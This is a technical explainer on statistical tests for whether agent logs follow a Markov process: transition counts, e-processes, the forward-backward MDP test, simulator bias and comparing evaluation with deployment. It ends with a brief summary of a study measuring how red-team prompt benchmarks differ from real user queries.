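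The check catches some patterns that G misses. For example, suppose a sequence repeats easy, easy, hard, hard forever. Half of the easy steps and half of the hard steps are followed by a hard step, so G is close to zero, as it would be for coin flips. The squared matrix predicts that the state two steps ahead will match the current one half the time, but in this sequence it never does.

But an i.i.d. sequence also passes this check, because all the rows of its transition matrix are the same and squaring such a matrix leaves it unchanged. The check therefore tests order 1 against longer memory, and distinguishing order 1 from order 0 requires G or a similar statistic.

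Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, applied the check to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They recorded the models' internal activations at the end of each sentence and fitted a model that assigns every sentence to one of a few hidden states, which may correspond to stages of reasoning. To test their model's assumption that the states form a Markov chain of order 1, they measured the difference between the squared transition matrix and the observed two-step matrix, divided by the size of the observed matrix, and compared the result with the same measure on shuffled sequences. For models trained specifically to reason, the real sequences had clearly smaller differences than the shuffled ones. For the ordinary models these were trained from, the result was less clear. BIC also favoured order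 1 over order 2 in the large majority of runs with reasoning models.

The comparison with shuffled sequences is weaker evidence than it looks, because a shuffled sequence also satisfies the Chapman-Kolmogorov relation, apart from sampling noise. States that persist also increase the norm of the observed matrix (up to 2.2 times with five equally common states), which shrinks the ratio even if the relation holds no better. The BIC comparison doesn't have these problems. However, both checks use states assigned by a model that assumes order 1, so they may be somewhat biased towards order 1.

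### Shuffling the record

Shuffling is better used to build a reference distribution for G. The evaluator computes G on the real record, shuffles the steps thousands of times, and computes G for each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a G at least as large as the real one. This needs no chi-square approximation, because every order of the steps is equally likely if the sequence is exchangeable.

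In a short record, this can change the conclusion. For the weather station's two twelve-day records, one can check all 495 possible orders of the days.

| Record | G | p-value from chi-square | p-value from all 495 orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered | 4.9 | 2.7% | 7.5% |
| Clustered | 4.2 | 4.1% | 8.9% |

The chi-square approximation makes both records significant at the 5% level, and the exact calculation makes neither significant.

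Shuffling can also test a more complicated analysis from end to end. Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences in each piece of reasoning and repeated their whole procedure. The hidden states became much less persistent, and the model with hidden states predicted the next activations worse than a simple linear model did. So their hidden states depend on the order of the sentences, regardless of exactly how many earlier states the next state depends on.

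### How long must the record be?

With two kinds of situation, the power of the test depends mainly on the lag-one correlation ρ. If the steps are independent, the correlation estimated from n steps varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. To detect a true correlation of ρ with 80% power at the 5% level, √n × ρ has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, so n ≈ 7.85/ρ².

| Lag-one correlation | Transitions needed |
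| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 785 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 |
| 0.01 | 78,500 |

The example's correlation of 0.667 is strong enough to detect easily with 200 transitions. A correlation of 0.1 would give a significant result in only about 29% of records of that length, so an evaluator who finds no significant dependence can conclude little more than that any dependence probably isn't strong. BIC is stricter than the significance test. With 785 transitions, it selects the Markov model about 59% of the time when the correlation is 0.1.

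### Clustering without carry-over

A significant G does not prove that one step influences the next. Suppose a service has two groups of users. One group never makes hard requests, and 20% of the other group's requests are hard. Each user's requests are i.i.d. With 1,000 transitions from each group, the pooled table is, on average:

| This request | Next easy | Next hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 1,640 | 160 |
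| Hard | 160 | 40 |

Overall, 10% of requests are hard, but the share rises to 20% among requests that follow a hard one. G is about 20, and i.i.d. requests would produce a value that large less than once in 100,000 records. Yet one request has no effect on the next. The share is higher after a hard request only because a hard request shows that the user belongs to the second group.

Mixing i.i.d. sources with different hard rates produces a lag-one correlation equal to the variance of the rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall hard rate. Here the correlation is 0.01/0.09 = 0.11.

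Drift has the same effect. If none of a single user's requests are hard in the first 1,000 steps and 20% are hard in the next 1,000, the table differs by at most one transition. A gradual change is harder to detect. If the rate rises steadily from 0% to 20%, a hard request is followed by another 13.3% of the time, and the correlation is 0.037, which takes about 5,700 transitions to detect with 80% power. Large deployment logs are easily that long, so a slow trend can make almost any of them look like the output of a process with memory.

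The remedy is to stratify, counting transitions separately for each group or period. In the second group of users, the counts are 640, 160, 160 and 40, exactly what independence predicts, so G is zero. The first group has no hard requests, so there is nothing to test. With many strata, the evaluator adds the values of G and their degrees of freedom, or shuffles only within each stratum. Anderson and Goodman also provided a test of whether the transition probabilities stay constant over time, which can show whether drift is a problem.

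To stratify by time, the evaluator must judge how long to make the periods. Long periods leave some drift inside them, and short ones remove real dependence along with the drift. A month-long hard spell looks like drift in a two-month log and like memory in a ten-year log. For a short log, the evaluator cannot tell which description is right from statistics alone and has to know something about the cause, such as whether the service changed its user interface that month.

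*Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013) tested each person's choices separately. People made repeated free choices between pressing a left or right button in one experiment, and between adding and subtracting numbers in the other. Fisher's exact test on each person's transitions rejected independence for 7 of 12 people in the first experiment and 7 of 17 in the second. For one person in the second experiment, a rule that predicted each choice from the one before was right 73% of the time, but mostly because that person chose addition 71% of the time. The test found no significant dependence between that person's choices (p = 0.30).

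Differences between users are a false positive for carry-over, but they can still matter for an agent with memory. After one hard request from an unknown user, the chance that this user's next request is hard is 20%, compared with about 9% after an easy one. An agent that remembers the conversation can use this information, but shuffling requests across users removes it. When testing such an agent, the evaluator should therefore keep each user's requests together, although their order within a user makes no difference.

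### Significance and importance

With enough data, the test will detect dependence that is too weak to matter in practice. About 870,000 transitions are enough to detect a correlation of 0.003 with 80% power, but such a correlation increases the uncertainty of an average by only about 0.3%.

As in the last section, the effect of a given dependence varies with the quantity of interest. In a process with 10% hard steps, a correlation of 0.1 widens the margin of error of an average by up to about 10%, but it raises the chance that three given consecutive steps are all hard from 0.1% to 0.36%.

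Allefeld and colleagues measured the randomness of choices by the entropy rate, the average information in each new choice, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. On the pooled data it was 0.940 bits in the button experiment and 0.965 in the other, and they concluded that behaviour still approximated randomness. The dependence of each choice on the previous one looks larger when measured by prediction. The button-pressers switched sides about 65% of the time, and guessing from the previous choice was right 64% of the time. For an agent that has to predict the next choice, that is a large improvement on the 50% of a coin flip.

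The evaluator therefore needs a second calculation after a significant result. One option is to simulate the agent on the fitted Markov chain and on independent steps with the same marginal distribution, then check whether the scores differ enough to change the decision.

### Monitoring after release

So far, the evaluator has tested a record of fixed length once. After release, data keep arriving, and an engineer may want to raise the alarm as soon as situations begin to cluster. Running the G test every week and stopping at the first significant result is not valid, because each test is another chance for G to exceed 3.84 by luck. If the steps are independent and the engineer tests at ten equally spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if she keeps testing indefinitely.

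An e-process is a running measure of evidence that avoids this problem. It is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the steps are exchangeable. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected wealth is at most $1 whenever the engineer stops, even if she uses the data to decide when. The chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%, so the engineer can check the wealth after every step and raise the alarm if it reaches $20.

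A test martingale, the usual tool for such problems, cannot work here. It has a gambler bet on one step at a time, and every bet must be fair given the past. Suppose a bet turns $1 into $a if the next step is hard and $b if it is easy. Under the null hypothesis, the hard rate p could be anything, so the expected payoff pa + (1 − p)b must not exceed $1 for any p. Letting p approach 1 shows that a must be at most 1, and letting p approach 0 shows the same for b. No allowed bet can therefore win money, however strongly the steps depend on each other. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version of this result, which also covers supermartingales, games in which the gambler's expected wealth may fall.

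Their way out is to play a separate game against each possible hard rate and report the smallest wealth across all the games. This gives

R = (average likelihood over all Markov models of order 1) / (highest likelihood of any i.i.d. model).

Suppose the steps are i.i.d. with true rate p. The denominator is at least as large as the likelihood under p, so R never exceeds the wealth in the game against p. That game is fair, so R has an expected value of at most 1, which makes it valid. The engineer doesn't need to know p. Weighting the average in the numerator by Jeffreys' prior gives a formula that uses only the four transition counts and the number of steps of each kind.

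For the 200 transitions at the start of this section, R is about 1.8 billion. Putting the best-fitting Markov model in the numerator would give about 320 billion, but the result would not be a valid e-process, because choosing the model after seeing the data inflates it. Averaging lowers the logarithm of the evidence by about ln t after t steps. This loss is small when the process really is Markov, since the logarithm of R grows in proportion to t. In the two-state process, R should typically pass 20 after about 50 steps. At a correlation of 0.1, with 10% hard steps, it takes about 2,600 steps, compared with 785 for a single planned test with 80% power. The difference is roughly the number of extra steps needed to let the engineer check the result whenever she likes.

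Because the null hypothesis is exchangeability, R also remains valid when the engineer doesn't know which of the two groups above a user belongs to. If a user is picked at random from the two groups, their requests are exchangeable but not independent, since early requests give information about the group. The sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, as every infinite exchangeable sequence is, and Ramdas and colleagues show that a test valid for every i.i.d. sequence is also valid for such mixtures. The engineer can therefore run one e-process per user without false alarms caused by not knowing the group. She cannot run a single e-process on all users' requests joined end to end, because that record isn't exchangeable.

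R can miss dependence that does not appear in single transitions. For example, it goes to zero on the repeating sequence of two easy and two hard steps. Ramdas and colleagues suggest building a similar e-process for each higher order and taking a weighted average of them. With two categories of situation, the penalty on the logarithm of the e-process is about 2 ln t at order 2, compared with ln t at order 1. With 25 categories, the penalty is about 300 ln t even at order 1, so the method is practical only with a handful of categories.

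### Changes and other betting games

*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2026) describes this e-process as powerless against a change in the underlying rate. That is true in the long run, because the steps after the change are i.i.d. again and eventually dominate the record, but a big change can trigger an alarm before then. If 1,000 easy steps precede a switch to 20% hard steps, R typically climbs to about 40 within 500 steps and then falls below 0.1 by the time 4,000 have passed. An engineer would probably catch the rise if she checked continuously, but might miss it if she checked twice a year. An alarm shows only that the sequence is not exchangeable, so she would still have to stratify by time to distinguish drift from carry-over.

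The conformal test martingale, which scores how unusual each new step is compared with those before it, is more powerful than the e-process at detecting changes but has little power against Markov dependence. Choe and Ramdas show that running both methods and averaging the results is invalid if the engineer also looks at the raw data when deciding to stop. They simulated i.i.d. sequences with 30% ones and stopped each at the first run of five zeros. At that point, the conformal wealth averaged 1.39, above the permitted limit of 1, while the e-process averaged 0.25. To correct for this, they shrink the conformal evidence before averaging. The reduction is logarithmic, so strong evidence remains strong.

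Betting on pairs also avoids the failure of one-step bets. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (Saha and Ramdas, 2023) lets the gambler see the next two observations without their order and then bet on which came first. Both orders are equally likely if the sequence is exchangeable, whatever the hard rate, but dependence makes one order more likely. In the two-state process, suppose the last step was hard and the next two are one hard and one easy. Hard-then-easy has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while easy-then-hard has probability 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.01. Hard-then-easy is therefore 21 times as likely, and the best bet almost doubles the gambler's money if that order occurs. In practice, the gambler estimates these probabilities from earlier steps.

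The main advantage of pairwise betting is that it also works for continuous measurements, such as response times or sensor readings, which R cannot handle. A minor drawback is that the engineer may stop only after an even number of steps. The larger drawback in this example is that pairwise betting is slow, because there is nothing to bet on when both observations in a pair are the same, and most pairs are the same in a process with long spells. Even a gambler who knew the true transition probabilities would typically need about 360 steps to reach $20, compared with about 50 for R.

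*Testing exchangeability in the batch mode with e-values and Markov alternatives* (Vovk, 2023) tests a finished record instead of a stream. Its e-value is the probability of the observed order under an average of Markov models, divided by the probability of that order if all orders of the same steps are equally likely. The method works like a permutation test but needs no shuffling, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the record. For the 200 transitions, assuming the record starts and ends with an easy step, the e-value is about 46 billion.

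An engineer can compute one such e-value per user and, if the users are independent, multiply them. Each e-value compares a user's requests only with other orders of the same requests, so differences in hard rates between users cannot cause a false alarm. Vovk warns that the logarithm of the e-value can be extremely volatile, so its average over many records may poorly predict its value for any one record. A low e-value for one user is therefore weak evidence that the user's requests are exchangeable.

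## How is the Markov property tested when the agent's actions shape the data?

Counting transitions works when a record contains only a few kinds of situation and the agent does not influence them. A record of diabetes treatment meets neither condition. Blood glucose is continuous, so the same reading rarely occurs twice, and every dose of insulin changes later readings.

Sorting the readings into classes would again give a table with more cells than the record can fill. Ten levels of glucose and five each of food, exercise and insulin make about 2.4 trillion combinations over four hours, and six patients with 1,100 hours of data each supply only 6,600 hours. An evaluator could use fewer classes, but coarse classes can make a process appear to have more memory than it does. If "high" covers everything from slightly raised to dangerous, the previous reading helps show where in that range the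 current one falls, even if knowing the exact current reading would make the previous one redundant.

The agent's actions also affect which state comes next. In the earlier example, half of the greedy agent's easy steps led to a hard one, and none of the careful agent's did. A transition matrix of the states alone therefore describes one agent in one environment and is a poor guide to what another agent would face. If an agent alternated between greedy and careful steps, earlier states would help predict the next state even when the current one was known, because they would help reveal which kind of step comes next.

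### Past and future, given the present

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, therefore test a hypothesis that includes the actions. Write S_t for the state at step t and A_t for the action. The hypothesis is that

given S_t and A_t, the next state S_{t+1} is independent of all earlier states and actions.

This conditional independence is the Markov property of an MDP. The past can influence the future only through the present state and action.

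Whether the hypothesis holds depends on what the state includes. Suppose the weather station chooses each day whether to transmit or sleep. If the log contains only the weather, the action and whether the station was running, the hypothesis is false, because two earlier cloudy days make a shutdown tomorrow more likely. If the log also contains the battery charge, those two days add no information about tomorrow (assuming the weather has order 1).

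### Forward-backward learning

The test uses two prediction models. The forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the backward model predicts the previous state and action from the current ones. If the current state and action contain everything from the past that helps predict the next state, the two models' errors, or residuals, are unrelated and their product averages zero. Otherwise, the average will usually differ from zero.

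A simplified version without actions shows why the test needs both learners. Suppose that glucose, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, follows a linear process of order 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between successive hours and 0.25 between hours two apart. The forward learner predicts a times the current reading, and the backward learner predicts b times the current reading. The best value of both a and b is 0.5. The average product of the residuals is

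0.25 − 0.5a − 0.5b + ab = (0.5 − a)(0.5 − b).

If either learner is exactly right, the average is zero however wrong the other one is. Statisticians call this double robustness. If both are slightly wrong, with a = b = 0.45, the average is 0.0025. With 10,000 readings, chance alone moves it by about 0.0075, so a test at the 5% level would reject a true hypothesis about 6% of the time. Without the backward learner (b = 0), the same forward learner would leave a bias of 0.025, and the test would reject a true hypothesis about 82% of the time.

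With real memory, the average is nonzero even if both learners are perfect. For example, if readings two hours apart had a correlation of 0.45 instead of 0.25, the average would be 0.45 − 0.5² = 0.20.

Because the two errors multiply, each learner can improve fairly slowly as data accumulate. With N observations, each error only needs to shrink faster than 1/N^(1/4) for their product to shrink faster than the chance variation, which is proportional to 1/√N. The test can therefore use flexible machine-learning methods, which handle many variables but converge slowly.

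Products of the raw readings would detect only linear relationships. The actual test replaces each state with waves, the cosine and sine of a randomly weighted sum of its variables. The averages of such waves over all possible weights determine a probability distribution completely. Writing X for a state and its action together, the test averages

[exp(iμ·S_{t+q+1}) − φ(μ|X_{t+q})] × [exp(iν·X_{t−1}) − ψ(ν|X_t)],

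where exp(iz) = cos z + i sin z, μ and ν are the random weights, φ is the forward prediction and ψ the backward one. The number q sets how far apart the past and future steps are. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Draw 100 random pairs of weights and consider every q from 0 to 8.
2. Split the trajectories (here, patients) into three groups. Train both learners on two groups and compute the residuals on the third, then rotate. This prevents a learner from looking accurate because it has memorised the data.
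3. Average the products over all steps. With 100 pairs of weights, nine values of q, and a real and an imaginary part, this gives 1,800 averages. After scaling each by the square root of the number of terms, take the largest in absolute value as the test statistic.
4. Estimate how the averages vary together, simulate normal random numbers with the same covariances, and record the largest absolute value in each simulation. The critical value is the level that only 5% of these maxima exceed. It therefore allows for having picked the largest of 1,800 numbers.

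Shi and colleagues use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, as the learners. One forest works for all 100 sets of weights because it finds similar situations in the training data and can average any of the waves over them.

The test assumes that the agent followed a fixed policy and chose each action from the current state alone. If the agent has a longer memory, its choices carry information from the past to the future, and an accurate backward learner no longer compensates for an inaccurate forward one. These assumptions seriously limit the test's use on logs from agents that keep notes or learn during use.

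### How often the test is wrong

To check the test, Shi and colleagues fitted a linear model of order 4 to data from real diabetes patients and used it to simulate 10, 15 or 20 patients for eight weeks (1,344 hours). Across 500 simulations, the test's rejection rate for orders of 4 and above was close to the significance level in almost all cases. It rejected orders below 4 more often as the number of patients grew.

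The test did much worse in later simulations by Zhou, Shi and colleagues (*Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series*, 2023). They adapted it to a single long series without actions and compared it with a new version that replaces the forests with generative models. The forward generator produces 100 random samples of the next state given the current one, and the prediction is the average of the wave over these samples. The backward generator does the same for the previous state. Both are mixture density networks, which are neural networks that describe a distribution as a blend of bell curves. The table shows how often each version rejected a given order at the 5% level for a linear series of three variables with a true order of 3.

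| Order tested | Forests, 500 steps | Generators, 500 steps | Forests, 1,500 steps | Generators, 1,500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.0% | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 25.8% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3 (true) | 42.2% | 5.2% | 93.4% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.8% |

The forest version wrongly rejects the true order more often as the record gets longer. One would expect this pattern if the learners' errors shrink too slowly, because the bias then grows relative to the chance variation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it happens because the forest test was not designed for time series. In the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi (2025), a co-author of both tests, considers the p-values from the generative version more reliable. Shi adds that other generative models, such as diffusion models, would work in the same way.

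Neither version can detect every kind of memory, because both average over the present state and action. Suppose the state is either high or low and the agent tosses a coin at every step. After heads, the next state matches the one before the present state 90% of the time, and after tails it is the opposite 90% of the time. The earlier state therefore helps predict the next one if the coin is known, but the relationship is positive after heads and equally negative after tails, so the products average zero at every q, however long the record is. Zhou and colleagues describe a variant that multiplies by a further wave of the states in between and would detect all such cases, but it takes more computation and was less powerful than the main test in their experiments.

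### Selecting the order

To test whether an MDP has order k, the evaluator merges the last k states, and the actions between them, into one larger state and applies the same test. She starts with k = 1 and increases k until the test no longer rejects the Markov property.

Shi and colleagues tested the Markov property in hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state was average glucose, food and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose, divided into five levels. The p-values for Markov orders 1 to 4 were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so at the 1% level they selected order 4. The next hour's state would then depend on the current hour and the three before it. This is plausible, since insulin keeps working for several hours.

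The generative version gave 0, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.240. At the 5% level it also selects order 4, but at the 1% level it would stop at order 3 or earlier. Pooling the patients may also have contributed to the rejections. If patients respond differently to insulin, earlier readings help identify which kind of patient the data come from, just as a hard request helped identify the user's group in the last section.

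As a further check, Shi and colleagues learned a treatment policy for each order from three patients and estimated its value on the other three, repeating this for all 20 ways of splitting the six. The policy for order 4 had the best estimate, −52.6, where 0 is a perfect score. Order 1 scored −90.8, and the clearest result is that one hour of data is not enough. The evidence for exactly order 4 is weaker, because order 8 scored −54.9 and order 3 scored worse than order 2. The estimates also have no error bars, and the method estimates each policy's value under its own assumed order.

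Repeated testing can stop too early or too late. With 500 steps, the generative test in the table usually stops at order 2, because it rejects that order only 26% of the time. More data fixes this, but a test at the 5% level still rejects the true order about 5% of the time, however long the record is. Ye, Zhu and Zhu (2024), in *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process*, point out that these errors accumulate and can make the selected order inconsistent even in large samples. They propose an estimator that converges to the true order.

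### When no order is long enough

If the test rejects every order up to, say, 10, Shi and colleagues conclude that the process is probably a POMDP, in which the agent does not observe the full state. They demonstrate this with a standard puzzle in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors. The agent can listen as often as it likes, with a 70% chance each time of hearing the tiger on the correct side. It loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and earns 10 if it opens the other. In the simulated logs, the agent listened 20 times and then opened a door at random.

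The sounds all depend on where the tiger is but do not influence each other. No fixed number of recent sounds contains all the information in the earlier ones, so a Markov model of any fixed order is wrong. With at least 100 games, the test rejected orders up to 7 almost every time. When Shi and colleagues added the tiger's location to the state, the rejection rate fell to about the significance level.

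Violations of the Markov property are harder to detect at higher orders. If the last ten sounds all came from the left, the tiger is almost certainly on the left, and an eleventh sound adds very little. Failing to reject order 10 is therefore weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Rejecting every order tested is not conclusive either, since drift, differences between users or a memory longer than 10 steps could also cause it.

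### Why a one-step simulator can rank agents wrongly

A hidden state matters for evaluation because developers often build a simulator from logged transitions. Suppose an evaluator treats the last sound as the state of the tiger game and fits a simulator to the logs. It will correctly repeat the last sound 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and opening the door on the other side will correctly be safe 70% of the time. Now let two agents play, ignoring any cost of listening. Their average scores are:

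| Agent | Real game | One-step simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listens once, opens the other door | −23 | −23 |
| Listens 20 times, goes by the majority | +6 | about −41 |

In the real game, the majority of 20 sounds is right 97% of the time. In the simulator, the tiger doesn't stay in one place, and only the last sound affects what is behind the doors. The patient agent does worse there because the majority differs from the last sound about 41% of the time. The simulator reproduces every one-step frequency in the logs but still ranks the agents in the wrong order.

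Comparing simulated and real transitions two steps ahead would reveal the problem, which would not show up in a one-step comparison. A sound in the real game matches the one two places earlier 58% of the time, compared with 51% in the simulator.

When the Markov property holds, some policy that uses only the current state does at least as well as any policy that remembers the past. A simulator that generates each step from an incomplete state imposes this property on a process that lacks it, so it tends to undervalue agents that use memory to infer the missing information.

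### Replaying a log to a learning algorithm

An agent that learns during use is also hard to test on logged data, even if the state is complete. Its developer cannot train it on 70% of a log and test it on the rest, because online it would have chosen other actions and collected different data. In *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016) propose three methods that let the algorithm choose its actions and return a logged outcome for each one.

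The queue method sorts the log entries into piles, one for each state-action pair, and shuffles each pile. When the algorithm takes an action, it receives the top entry of the matching pile, which contains a reward and the next state. The evaluator never reuses an entry and stops when the algorithm needs one from an empty pile. Shuffling is valid because, under the Markov property, all entries in a pile are independent draws from the same distribution.

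Per-state rejection sampling sorts logged entries into one pile per state, then accepts or rejects each entry so that the accepted actions occur as often as the algorithm would choose them. Suppose the logged agent chose between two actions with equal probability, and the algorithm would choose the first 80% of the time. The evaluator accepts every entry with the first action and a quarter of those with the second, so about 80% of the accepted entries have the first action.

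Per-episode rejection sampling does the same with whole episodes. Because it never splices steps from different episodes, it does not need the Markov property.

| Method | Needs the Markov property | Needs the logged agent's action probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queue | Yes | No |
| Per-state rejection | Yes | Yes |
| Per-episode rejection | No | Yes |

All three assume that the environment does not change over time and that the log contains the actions the algorithm selects. If both assumptions hold, every outcome the algorithm receives has the same distribution as it would online, given what has happened so far.

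Averages over many runs can still be biased, because some runs stop earlier than others. If the logged agent took one action 99% of the time, runs in which the algorithm prefers the other action soon exhaust the data, so the long runs over-represent the common action. A variant of the per-episode method removes this bias for the runs that continue by accepting every episode with the same overall probability, but in the experiments it usually accepted hardly any episodes.

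Mandel and colleagues compared per-state rejection with a fitted simulator on SixArms, an artificial MDP with seven states. They used 100 datasets of 100 episodes each and checked the estimates against 1,000 runs in the true environment. The simulator was fairly accurate at first but soon gave very poor estimates, which made the algorithm appear to learn much faster than it did. SixArms has no hidden state, so the errors probably came from the small amount of data. For instance, if a state and action occurred once in the log, the simulator repeated that outcome every time, which makes an environment easier to learn. Per-state rejection was much more accurate, and it stopped when it ran out of data.

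They also used logs from 11,550 players of Treefrog Treasure, a game that teaches fractions, to see how long each method could continue an evaluation. In one comparison with four decisions per episode, the per-episode method simulated an average of 261 players and the per-state method 174. Even the larger number is only about 2% of the players in the log. The experiment measured only the length of the evaluation, because nobody knew how the algorithm would have performed with these players.

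On an artificial problem with six states but 20 steps per episode, the per-episode method accepted very few episodes, and the other two methods lasted much longer. The chance of accepting a whole episode falls with each added step. In the 80% example, the evaluator accepts 62.5% of single steps, but it would accept only 24% of episodes with three such choices and one in 12,000 with twenty.

The tiger logs are an exception, because their 20 steps contain only one real choice. The queue method would mix sounds from games with the tiger on different sides and repeat the simulator's mistake. The per-episode method would keep each tiger with its own sounds, and it could use about half of the games to test an agent that listens 20 times and follows the majority of the sounds. It could not test the agent that listens only once, because in no logged game did the agent open a door after a single sound.

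## How can evaluation and deployment be compared, and the difference bounded or corrected?

An evaluator who has one record from the evaluation environment and one from deployment, both in their original order, can test whether the same process produced them. If it didn't, she can calculate how much the difference could change an agent's score, or reweight the evaluation results to correct for it.

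### Comparing transitions

Counting how often each kind of situation occurs in the two records compares only their marginal distributions. She has to count consecutive pairs to compare the order as well. Here the deployment record has the 200 transitions used earlier, and the evaluation record has the counts that shuffling the same steps would give on average.

| Transition | Evaluation (shuffled) | Deployment |
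| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to easy | 162 | 174 |
| Easy to hard | 18 | 6 |
| Hard to easy | 18 | 6 |
| Hard to hard | 2 | 14 |

Both records have 180 easy steps and 20 hard ones, so a test on single observations finds no difference at all.

*Convergence diagnostics for MCMC draws of a categorical variable* (2017) describes Billingsley's chi-square test of whether several records have the same transition matrix. The evaluator pools the records to estimate each transition probability, then compares each observed count O with the count E expected from the pooled probability, again using Σ (O − E)²/E. In the pooled data, 24 of 360 easy steps and 16 of 40 hard steps led to a hard one, so the expected counts in each record are 12 easy-to-hard transitions and 8 hard-to-hard ones. The easy rows contribute 6.4 to the statistic and the hard rows 15.0, for a total of 21.4. With two records and m kinds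 of situation, the test has m(m − 1) degrees of freedom, which is 2 here. Two records from the same chain would differ at least this much about once in 45,000 comparisons.

When there are many kinds of situation, the table again has too many cells for the data. One option is to fit a model with d parameters to each record and compare the parameters, which needs only d degrees of freedom. *Robust Parametric Inference for Finite Markov Chains* (2020) gives a test of this kind. For continuous data with many variables, *Recurrent Neural Goodness-of-Fit Test for Time Series* (2024) summarises the history up to each step as a vector and compares how one vector leads to the next in real and generated sequences. Another option is to train a classifier to tell the two kinds of record apart, as researchers have done for simulated tool use.

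### Why ordinary permutation tests fail

A permutation test pools the steps of both records, splits them at random into two groups, and checks how often the groups differ as much as the real records do. This works when the steps are independent, but when they are clustered, two real records from the same process differ more than two shuffled groups do.

If a permutation test at the 5% level compared two records of 1,000 consecutive steps from the two-state process, it would report a significant difference about 38% of the time, although the process is the same. This is because clustering makes the variance of the share of hard steps five times as large as it would be for independent steps. *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data* (2024) has another two-state example, in which shuffling the time periods gives a critical value of 2.12 instead of the correct 3.33. The transition-table test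 avoids this problem if the process has order 1, because it allows each step to depend on the one before.

Block methods shuffle stretches of consecutive steps, which keeps most of the dependence between steps. In the two-state example, blocks of 10 steps reduce the false-alarm rate from 38% to about 9%, and blocks of 50 to about 6%. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to shuffle.

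*A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) gets a similar effect without cutting up the record. Its test needs only a measure of similarity between two observations (a kernel), so it also works for data such as sounds. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the average similarity within each record with the average similarity between records. To find out how large the MMD gets by chance, the test multiplies each observation's contribution by a random number that changes slowly over time. Neighbouring observations get nearly the same multiplier, so they still vary together, as they do in the real record.

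They compared independent draws, dependent draws from a Gibbs sampler (an algorithm that generates each random point from the previous one) and artificial sounds. In every case below, both records had the same distribution, so a correct test would reject 5% of the time.

| Records compared | Permutation test | Wild bootstrap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent and independent | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Independent and dependent | 52.8% | 5.2% |
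| Dependent and dependent | 68.0% | 6.0% |
| Two sounds | 96.5–99.5% | 11.4–14.5% |

The sound records had unequal lengths, so they needed a different version of the wild bootstrap. That version still gave too many false alarms, although fewer as the records got longer. All these tests compare single observations, so to detect a difference in the order of observations, the evaluator can treat each consecutive pair as one observation.

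These methods assume that the influence of the past fades. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) illustrates the problem when it doesn't, using a two-state chain that almost never changes state. One record from this chain may be all easy and another all hard, so the two look as different as possible even though they come from the same source. As a result, no test can limit false alarms to a chosen rate for every Markov chain and also be sure to detect every real difference eventually. The evaluator needs some reason from outside the records to believe that they are much longer than the time the process typically stays in one state.

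### When can an evaluator say that the two match?

A non-significant result doesn't show that two environments match. Suppose the step after a hard one is also hard 50% of the time in a simulator and 70% of the time in deployment. With 20 hard steps recorded from each, a test comparing these rates misses the difference about three times in four. But if 10% of all steps are hard in both environments, the simulator produces only about half as many runs of three hard steps as deployment does.

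The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that evaluation and deployment differ by at least some margin, and the evaluator has to reject this before she can claim a match. In the simplest version, she computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims a match only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The chance of a false match is then at most about 5%.

If 14 of 20 hard steps in each record lead to another hard step, the observed difference is zero, but the interval is about ±24 percentage points, so the evaluator cannot claim a match to within 10 points. If the true difference is zero, she needs about 360 hard steps in each record, or about 3,600 steps of all kinds, for an 80% chance of showing such a match. A margin of 1 point requires about 360,000 steps of all kinds in each record. The row for easy steps must pass the same test.

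*Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (2019) defines a test that compares whole transition matrices when the evaluator knows one chain exactly, as she may with a simulator. She chooses a tolerance ε and an error rate δ. Given a long enough record from the other chain, the test accepts an identical chain and rejects any chain more than ε away, each with probability at least 1 − δ. Acceptance is good evidence that deployment is within ε of the simulator, but a chain that differs by less than ε may be accepted or rejected.

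### Red-team prompts and real queries

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from language models, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. One similarity score used the words that prompts share, and the other used a neural network that represents each sentence as a vector. On both scores, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055).

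These scores show that the benchmarks are narrow. They are weaker evidence that the benchmarks differ from real queries, because real queries are so varied that two of them may be no more alike than a query and a benchmark prompt. Checking this also requires the average similarity among real queries, which the MMD takes into account. Kaur reports that the MMD and another distance confirm the separation between the benchmarks and real queries. But the two benchmarks are about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so Kaur doesn't think they can be combined to locate deployment.

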